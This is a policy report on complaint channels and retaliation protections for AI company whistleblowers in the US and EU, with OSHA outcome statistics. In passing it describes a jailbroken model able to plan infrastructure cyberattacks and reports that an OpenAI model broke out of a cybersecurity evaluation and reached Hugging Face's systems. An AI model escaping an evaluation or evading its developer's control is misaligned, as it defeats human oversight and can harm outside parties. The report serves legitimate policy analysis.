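# Complaint Channels for AI Whistleblowers: Receiving Bodies, Technical Expertise and Funding

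## What AI company staff can complain about, and the two kinds of complaint

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone with the power to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for such reports. In the United States, Congress has passed these laws one industry or subject at a time, such as railways, food processing and nuclear power, and some states have added broader ones. Whistleblowing at artificial intelligence (AI) companies is a more recent topic. Their researchers and engineers may learn of a worrying test result, or a security weakness that would let a thief copy a model, long before any outsider does.

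An AI company employee makes a disclosure by reporting to the authorities that the company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger. If the employer then dismisses, demotes or otherwise punishes the employee for the disclosure, the employee can bring a retaliation complaint. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of official vocabulary. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety and also investigates retaliation under 25 federal laws, but it uses the term "whistleblower complaint" only for a retaliation complaint. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) gives the example of a roofer who tells OSHA that she has no protection against falls, and whose employer then suspends her. Her complaint about the suspension is the whistleblower complaint, and a different official handles her report about fall protection.

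An AI tester would be in a similar position to the roofer if her employer dismissed her after she reported that a new model gives usable help with cyberattacks. Someone with experience of evaluating models has to judge whether she is right, because that depends on how the tests ran and what the model did. Employment investigators routinely judge whether an employer dismissed someone for making a report, using dates, emails, performance reviews and the treatment of colleagues. The law often gives the two jobs to different institutions. Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, disclosures would go to regulators, the Attorney General or Congress, and retaliation complaints would go to the Secretary of Labor.

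### From intake to remedy

Each regulator handles disclosures in its own way. In workplace safety, for example, a worker contacts OSHA, and staff sort, or triage, the report by jurisdiction, credibility and urgency. A safety officer or industrial hygienist then inspects the site. If they find a violation, OSHA issues a citation and proposes a penalty, which the employer can contest before an independent commission and then in court. The worker's role is to supply information, so a successful disclosure ends a hazard or costs the company money but does not by itself give the worker anything. This process works only if there is a rule to enforce and an inspector who can recognise the hazard on sight, and AI disclosures may lack both.

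The process for retaliation complaints is more uniform. OSHA handles complaints from many industries under many laws, and according to its *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*, its investigations are much the same whichever law applies. Workers can file by telephone, by post, online or in person, but they must do so within 30 to 180 days, depending on the law. A worker who files with the wrong agency may still meet the deadline. For example, if someone files a retaliation complaint with the aviation regulator, which cannot give a dismissed worker any personal relief, OSHA treats the complaint as filed on that date.

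Triage comes next. An investigator interviews the worker to find out whether the complaint is in time, whether the law covers both parties, and whether the story, if true, contains the four elements of retaliation:

- the worker did something that the law protects, such as making a disclosure;
- the employer knew of it or suspected it;
- the employer took some action that could deter a reasonable employee from speaking up;
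- the protected act helped to cause that action.

Complaints that lack one of these do not proceed past this stage. The manual requires staff to contact every complainant first. In a separate directive, OSHA wrote that this duty had put "great strain" on its investigators, because it covers even complaints that are plainly unfit for investigation.

The complaints that remain go to an investigator who represents neither side. The employer receives a copy of the complaint, so a worker who wants a remedy cannot stay anonymous to it. The employer responds with a written statement of its position, which the worker may rebut. The investigator then tests the employer's explanation by checking whether the worker committed the alleged misconduct, whether the company has punished others for the same thing, and whether its story has changed over time.

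To find for the worker, OSHA needs "reasonable cause" to believe that retaliation occurred, a standard somewhat below the balance of probabilities that applies at a hearing. Such a decision, called a merit finding, can bring reinstatement, back pay, damages and lawyers' fees. Under 22 of the 25 laws, the losing side can object and have an administrative law judge at the Department of Labor hear the case, with further review by a board and usually a federal appeals court. Fifteen of those laws also have a "kick-out" provision, which lets the worker take the claim to a federal district court if the department has issued no final decision after 180 or 210 days. Under the other three laws, which include the Occupational Safety and Health Act itself, the department has to sue on the worker's behalf, and a worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can ask only for a review by OSHA's national office.

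The hazard that led to the complaint is handled separately. OSHA sends a copy of the complaint to the partner agency for the relevant law, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a power plant, and generally advises the worker to report the hazard there. If that agency is about to inspect, OSHA can hold back its letter to the employer to avoid revealing the visit. This arrangement is sensible where a partner agency exists. The manual's 2022 list has about twenty, from the Coast Guard to the tax authority, but none of them specializes in AI, and none of the 25 laws is about AI.

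### Reasonable belief, contributing factor, substantial and specific danger

Under most of the laws that OSHA enforces, a worker who makes a mistaken report is still protected if she reasonably believed, in good faith, that the conduct broke the law in question. Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company reads internal results that contradict what the company told its investors about safety tests, and she reports this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, may protect staff of listed companies who report deception of shareholders. If a second round of tests, unknown to the engineer, turns out to have supported the company's statement, she keeps her protection as long as her belief was reasonable given what she had seen.

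A retaliation complaint can also raise technical questions. The investigator must decide whether the engineer could reasonably have read the results as she did, though not whether the company misled anyone about its model. OSHA describes its investigators as experts in the information needed to prove the elements of retaliation. That expertise is legal and factual, and doesn't include interpreting a model evaluation. The same difficulty arises when a company says it dismissed a researcher for poor work, because someone then has to judge the work.

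Next comes causation, on which the 25 laws set three different tests.

| Test | What the worker has to show | How the employer can still win | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | The disclosure affected the decision in some way, alone or with other factors | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | 16, including those on corporate fraud, aviation and nuclear safety |
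| Motivating factor | The disclosure was a substantial factor | Evidence that it would more likely than not have done the same anyway | 6 environmental laws |
| But-for cause | The employer would not have acted without the disclosure | Evidence that it would have acted anyway defeats the claim itself | 3, including the Occupational Safety and Health Act |

The contributing-factor test favors workers most. Suppose a company dismisses a tester three weeks after she reports a model to a regulator, and her manager cites deadlines that she did miss. If her report played even a small part in the decision, she has met the test. The company then avoids liability only by showing it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. Under the but-for test, she would lose if the company would have dismissed her for the deadlines anyway.

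Even a generous test requires evidence, and the employer holds most of it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The short interval would help her case before OSHA, though the discrimination allegation would weaken it if it held up. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and an investigator could do so only with access to personnel files, internal messages and witnesses.

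The phrase "substantial and specific danger" determines what a worker may report when the employer has broken no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* traces it to the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and to an Illinois statute that covers employees across that state. The Senate's AI bill also uses it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a case that would qualify. A routine safety evaluation finds that a new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade. This danger has a known source, a mechanism and a rough size. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative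 future harms will probably fall outside the phrase. An example might be an engineer's sincere warning to a regulator that ever larger models will one day escape human control. Many of AI staff's concerns fall between these two cases.

### Why AI disclosures are hard to place

Most whistleblower laws protect reports about violations of some other law. California's general statute, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), protects people who report a violation of a law or regulation. Much of what AI staff fear violates no law or regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own published safety policy. This may be dangerous and may well break the company's promises,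 but it does not necessarily violate a statute. California has since passed SB 53, which covers some reports of catastrophic risk whether or not the company has broken a law.

The cyberattack case is no easier. Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges after a disaster, but that the illegality is highly uncertain beforehand. They compare it with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time courts had settled the question, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts held these lawful, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. An employee who had to be confident of a violation before speaking up would have waited years.

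Since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI explains that the immunity applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who gives the government confidential results about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack this immunity as well as protection against dismissal.

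A regulator would also struggle to find such a danger on its own, because the evidence is inside the company. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they publish. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the company does to reduce them. Those scores are two years old and may have changed. Senator Coons, a sponsor of the AI bill, said in a statement from his office (2025) that he had long worried about technology companies knowing much more about their products' harms than regulators do.

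Once the evidence is out, someone has to be able to understand it. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people able to identify a model's risks will often be the ones who helped to build it, and that government cannot realistically keep pace. They don't count qualified officials, so this is only an informed judgement. If they are right, triage will suffer seriously, because staff at a receiving body who cannot tell an alarming evaluation result from a routine one have no sound basis for deciding which report to open first.

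### What staff asked for in 2024

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had been pressuring departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). One departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. On 4 June, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

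The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Two concern retaliation. Companies should not enforce agreements that bar risk-related criticism or interfere with anyone's vested equity because of it, and they should not punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed. The other two concern disclosure. Companies should tolerate open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected, and should set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

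They asked for the independent organisation in addition to regulators, which suggests that they wanted both a reader who would understand the report and an authority that could act on it, and did not assume that one institution would be both. In return, they accepted that once an adequate process of this kind existed, staff should use it before going public. OpenAI responded mostly by pointing to internal measures. The Decoder reported that the company welcomed debate and said it would keep engaging with governments, and that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman.

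The letter did not name an independent organisation or say who would pay for one or what powers it would have. It also did not propose anyone to decide whether a company had broken its promise not to retaliate. Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation but does not remove it, because an employer may guess who complained. OSHA accepts an employer's suspicion that a worker complained as sufficient knowledge, and its manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which would identify the only lathe operator. A report on an evaluation that four people ran would not be much harder to trace. The letter's thirteen signatories, eleven of them from one company, were also a small and self-selected group, though they did know the work.

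Their requests raise practical questions that they could not answer in the letter. Should complaints from AI staff go to an existing regulator, a labour agency, a new office or some independent body? What expertise, legal powers and money would the recipient need? And why do so few workers who take retaliation complaints to a general-purpose agency such as OSHA win them?

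## Laws and official notices: which bodies accept complaints now

An employee of an AI company can send a complaint to any official. Legislation can protect her for doing so, require the official to read the complaint, and give the official some power to act on it. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that did part of this for AI staff. New York's Attorney General had invited AI staff to come forward, and Congress was still considering a bill.

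### California: the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue count as large and have further duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since.

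The act's strongest protection goes to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, to a "federal authority", or to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which now covers reports of SB 53 violations but still doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Contractors generally have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

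It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to one small team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill wanted.

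The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that evades control, or that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because of the oversight condition, the danger in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack case falls outside the definition if people direct the attacks, however large the damage. A tester who reported it to the Attorney General as a catastrophic risk would not have SB 53's protection.

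A whistleblower would do better to look for a commitment that the company has broken. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large ones to follow their own frameworks. If the company skipped a safeguard it committed to in its framework, the whistleblower can report a violation. Ignoring a published safety policy was not necessarily illegal when Bommasani and colleagues wrote, but it can now cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

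The numerical threshold is another problem. LawAI objects that nobody can calculate the harm from a novel risk so exactly, and that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. It might also exclude a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate accidents. Sayidali and colleagues discuss an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model evading its developer's control is a qualifying type of incident, so an employee who had predicted the escape could have met that part of the test. But she would have struggled to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

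On paper, the act protects anonymity better inside the company than outside it. A large developer must provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send the person who reported a monthly update and show the reports every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. However, the act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify that person, and LawAI thinks companies will often be able to do so. An employee may use the channel if she is worried in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry could be identified, dismissed and left without a claim under the act.

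Covered employees who go to the Attorney General can use the office's existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 does not require the office to accept anonymous reports or keep names confidential. It does exempt the reports from California's public-records law, so an employer cannot obtain one by filing a request. Hotline staff are supposed to refer calls to the appropriate government authority, but it is hard to say which authority that would be for a model with dangerous capabilities.

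Companies must report critical safety incidents to a different body, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate law-enforcement or public-safety authority, which may not be OES. An employee who suspects that her company has concealed such an incident therefore cannot find out by asking only one office. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, but the act requires it to review only the companies' reports. OES is not among the recipients to whom a covered employee may safely report a danger that breaks no law.

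Even if such a report reaches the right office, it may not lead to any action. LawAI argues that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate where nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The text of SB 53 supports this reading. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the transparency rules, and can pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The act does not empower either office to order a test, delay a release or require a fix.

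Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains that state attorneys general can also demand documents and compel testimony before filing a lawsuit, and that they have used general consumer-protection laws against AI companies without waiting for new legislation. An attorney general could use these powers if she suspected that a company had misled its customers about safety, but she would have little to allege if the company had described a dangerous model truthfully and followed its own framework. On 18 November 2026, California's government published recommendations for AI safety legislation that would go further. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, they include ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If the legislature enacted such powers, they would address part of LawAI's criticism.

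SB 53 provides no money or staff for either office to read these reports. LawAI wants both offices to have access to specialised expertise and to work closely together. From 1 January 2027, the act requires the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of covered employees' reports. OES must do the same for critical safety incidents. Each summary need only cover reports the office has reviewed, so it could leave out a backlog of unread ones.

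A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and benefits from the contributing-factor test. The judge must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the act. In deciding on relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For someone who has just lost her salary, temporary relief could be worth more than a larger award three years later. The state Labor Commissioner can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

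### New York: an invitation, and powers that arrive in 2027

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to bring their concerns to the state (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Her alert asked for "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity" (The Legal 500, *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). Workers file through a secure, confidential portal. In a note republished on the legal commentary site Mondaq, a law firm says it expects current and former employees, contractors and other insiders to use the portal.

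Workers who read "potentially illegal" can reasonably conclude that they need not identify a statute before filing, but the alert cannot expand the office's powers to act on their complaints. James can use the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires companies to take reasonable care of personal data. She can also seek civil remedies under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and has broad authority to enforce the law and protect New Yorkers' privacy. The SHIELD Act is well suited to a report that a company stores its users' conversations insecurely, but none of these laws easily covers a report that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen.

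James will gain new powers on 1 January 2027, when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish safety protocols, and it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* identifies the deadline for reporting incidents as the main difference, with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. James will be able to sue companies that do not comply. An article from the insurance publisher IRMI notes that individuals will not be able to sue.

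New York has also divided the work, much as California did. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make rules under the RAISE Act and set up a mechanism for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, while the Attorney General runs the portal for insiders. If a developer files an incident report that plays down what happened and one of its engineers sends the full story to the portal, the two documents will go to separate offices in either state, and someone will have to bring them together to compare them.

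On 17 November 2026, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise to investigations across her office and work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology. The Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI. In late November the office was still recruiting attorneys for the unit. Attorneys can draft a subpoena and judge whether a company broke its reporting duties, but they would normally need help to tell whether an evaluation result is alarming.

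New York protects whistleblowers better than California does. Its general whistleblower law covers a worker who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. LawAI points out that the law covers a risk of significant harm to even one person and, unlike California's, protects contractors. The tester with the cyberattack finding would have a much stronger retaliation claim if she worked in New York. She would bring that claim in court, since the Attorney General's portal is for disclosures, not retaliation claims.

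### Washington: a bill without a reader

The best-developed U.S. federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest current proposal, partly because courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe.

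Read strictly, the bill requires a report about a danger to concern the company's response to it. A tester who wrote to a regulator on the day she found a dangerous capability, before her managers had decided anything, might face the objection that nobody had yet failed to respond. It is uncertain whether that objection would succeed, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be a violation.

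The bill does not identify the "appropriate regulatory official" who would receive disclosures about AI. LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so there may be no such official. The bill also does not require any recipient to acknowledge the disclosure, investigate it or keep the sender's name confidential.

Its provisions on retaliation are far more precise. The worker files with the Secretary of Labor under the rules of the aviation whistleblower statute, so the contributing-factor test applies. If 180 days pass without a final decision, she can take the case to court and ask for a jury, unless she has delayed matters in bad faith. A worker who wins gets reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

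Under the bill, a worker can sue only if she has already filed with the department, and the aviation statute allows 90 days for that filing. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) refers to a six-year period for claims, but in the bill's text that limit applies to the court action. A worker who relied on the six years could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

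S. 1792 provides no funding. It would give the Department of Labor a new category of complaint, involving facts its investigators have rarely had to assess, but no extra staff to handle it. Its only provision for expertise would let workers who win their cases recover expert witness fees from their employers.

The bill was still pending in November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, its lead sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee has jurisdiction, and 22 groups have written to its chairman in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to become chairman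 of the HELP Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass by early January.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong push to add controls on chip exports. The whistleblower amendment will have no effect unless the final text includes it.

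In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a rival House proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft with its own whistleblower protections. The draft would have required the largest developers to have outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the maximum penalty as $1 million a day. The sponsors then split up the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills containing most of the package had passed the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules for frontier models had gone into a separate FRONTIER Act, which, according to Saxena, had not yet had a hearing. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting that bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to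 her changes.

The FRONTIER Act could weaken the state channels even if Congress never creates a federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In California and New York, those duties make it a violation to conceal an incident, which staff can report and an attorney general can punish. Without them, a Californian who is not a covered employee would often have nothing illegal to report. Trahan's version of 19 November would let state laws stand if they are more protective.

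### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI to the SEC

Without a dedicated AI regulator, some AI company staff have complained to existing agencies. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to examine the agreements and fine the company. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

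The complaint suited the SEC because it was about contracts. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and it specifically mentions confidentiality agreements. The rule applies whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. A securities lawyer can decide such a case by examining the agreements and how the company used them, without assessing whether its models are safe.

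Few of the concerns that AI staff have raised can be framed as claims that investors were misled. A worker who took a worrying evaluation result to the SEC would have to show that somebody misled investors about it. The agency does take on such cases involving AI. The Legal 500 cites its settled charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing", or misrepresenting how a business uses AI. If a company tells its investors the truth about a dangerous model, the SEC has no case.

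### The European Union: the AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a provider can report suspected breaches directly to the office. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. The office can send them follow-up questions through the tool without learning who they are, so staff can ask, for example, about a test result they do not understand.

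The AI Act also comes closer than any of the American laws to making the danger itself a breach. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. So if a tester reports that her employer released a model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, she is describing a possible violation, even if nobody has yet used the model in a cyberattack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider and get access to the model to evaluate it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

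The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, about eight months after the tool became available. Until then, staff who used the tool could count on the Directive's protection only if the breach also fell under another area it covers, such as product safety or data protection. The Directive now protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. California's law does not, which LawAI regards as a significant omission because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

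The Directive requires each member state to designate authorities to receive reports and to give them adequate resources. The authorities must have dedicated staff with specific training in handling reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the sender within three months, or six in justified cases, what they have done or plan to do about it. If they take no appropriate action in that time, the sender may go public and remain protected. SB 53 has no equivalent, and does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in an emergency.

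These rules have limits for AI staff. The training covers how to handle reports, so an official could complete it without having seen a model evaluation. The duties also fall on member states, and the Directive does not itself impose the deadlines on the AI Office. Retaliation claims go to national courts or authorities, where the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its actions. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but if her employer then dismisses her under a Californian contract, a European court is unlikely to help her much.

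### The channels compared

The table sets out the rules for each body. The entry for the Department of Labor assumes that Congress passes S. 1792.

| Body | Who may complain, and about what | Anonymity | What it can compel | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Covered employees on catastrophic risks; all employees on violations | No duty to allow it | Documents and testimony; penalties on large developers for violations | None in SB 53 |
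| California OES | Developers and the public, on critical safety incidents | No rule | No clear power to change a company's conduct | None in SB 53 |
| New York Attorney General | Insiders, on dangerous and potentially illegal activity | Confidential portal | Documents and testimony; lawsuits, including under the RAISE Act from 2027 | New AI unit, still hiring |
| US Department of Labor | Employees and contractors, on retaliation | None, as the employer is notified | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | None in S. 1792 |
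| SEC | Anyone, on possible securities violations | Possible | Documents, testimony and penalties | Its own whistleblower office and reward fund |
| EU AI Office | People connected with a model provider, on breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Documents, access to models, corrective measures, fines | The AI Act tells the Commission to build expertise there |
| EU national authorities | People reporting breaches of EU law learned of through work | Each country decides | Depends on national law | Adequate resources and trained staff required |

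An authority could comply with every rule in the table and still fail the people who use it. An automatic email satisfies the seven-day deadline for acknowledgement. "Adequate resources" might mean a team of engineers or half of one lawyer's time, and outsiders cannot tell how many people, if any, read the reports sent through a confidential portal. California's first yearly summaries, due in 2027, should include some counts, but these may be small and will not show whether the office understood the reports. The Department of Labor is easier to judge because OSHA has decided retaliation complaints for decades and publishes the results.

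## Outcome statistics: how often retaliation complaints succeed

OSHA's published tables show how its retaliation cases ended under each law. As of May 2026, the newest table on its statistics page covered fiscal year 2023, which ended in September 2023. OSHA's budget request for 2027 gives the number of complaints it handled in 2025, but not their outcomes.

The figures below, from OSHA's 2023 table, cover all the whistleblower laws it enforces combined, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud separately. Sarbanes-Oxley complaints are probably the most similar to those AI staff would bring, since they often depend on complicated evidence and involve large companies with many lawyers.

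| Outcome, fiscal year 2023 | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 | 2 |
| Settlement (two categories) | 868 | 17 |
| Dismissal | 2,154 | 73 |
| Withdrawal by the worker | 562 | 10 |
| Kick-out to federal court | 42 | 12 |
| Total determinations | 3,649 | 114 |

### Several success rates from one table

The success rate in these figures depends on which outcomes count as success and which cases are included. OSHA made a merit finding in 23 of 3,649 determinations, or 0.6%. It counts both merit findings and settlements as "positive outcomes", and these totaled 891, or 24%. Excluding workers who withdrew or went to court, on the ground that OSHA never ruled on their claims, reduces the total to 3,045 cases and raises the rate of positive outcomes to 29%.

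The same choices also affect the results for earlier years. Safety News Alert, a news site for employers, reported that from 2005 to 2014, 2% of OSHA's cases ended in merit findings, 22% in settlements, 58% in dismissals, 16% in withdrawals and 1% in kick-outs. The next table applies each calculation to both periods and to Sarbanes-Oxley cases. Its last column combines OSHA's tables for 2016 and 2017 with the later ones because each year has so few Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

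| Calculation | All laws, 2005–2014 | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit findings ÷ all determinations | 2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Merit findings ÷ merit findings and dismissals | 3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Positive outcomes ÷ all determinations | 24% | 24% | 17% | 21% |
| Positive outcomes ÷ all except withdrawals and kick-outs | 29% | 29% | 21% | 28% |

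For a worker deciding whether to file, 24% is the most useful of the 2023 figures, because she cannot know in advance whether she will withdraw. The merit-finding rate understates how often complaints succeed, because when OSHA's investigators think a complaint is strong, the agency tries to settle it before ruling. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) that about 95% of the complaints OSHA closed in fiscal year 2007 and classed as having merit ended in a settlement. The 29% rate makes success look more common than it is, because some of the workers who withdrew may have given up.

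The share of positive outcomes stayed between 24% and 27% every year from 2016 to 2023, but the number of merit findings fell from 63 to 23. OSHA's tables do not include a reason for the decline. OSHA may have settled more of the strong complaints, or become less willing to rule against employers.

These rates all exclude complaints that never became cases. OSHA triages complaints before it "dockets" them, or opens them for investigation. In fiscal year 2025 it received 14,125 complaints, docketed 3,352 and completed 3,245 investigations. If 24% of those investigations had a positive outcome for the worker, as in 2023, about 800 did, or roughly 6% of the complaints received. This estimate is a poor measure of OSHA's fairness because many of the complaints fell outside its jurisdiction. OSHA now has an online form that redirects people with such complaints to the right authority, and it expects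 to receive slightly fewer complaints as a result.

OSHA can screen out a large share of retaliation complaints without investigating them, even when they concern workplace safety, its own field. NELP, a workers' rights organisation, examined 1,744 retaliation complaints about COVID-19 that workers filed between April and early August 2020. OSHA had docketed one in five and dismissed or closed 54% without an investigation. NELP also criticised the agency for resolving only 2% in that period, but this criticism is weaker because many of the complaints were only weeks old.

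### Sarbanes-Oxley and aviation complaints

Workers who complain under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do somewhat worse than those who complain under other laws. Over the eight years to 2023, 247 of OSHA's 1,178 determinations under the Act were positive, or 21%, compared with 25% for all laws. The yearly rate varied from 15% to 24%, so the 17% rate in 2023 may be partly due to chance. OSHA made only 17 merit findings in the eight years, about two a year nationwide.

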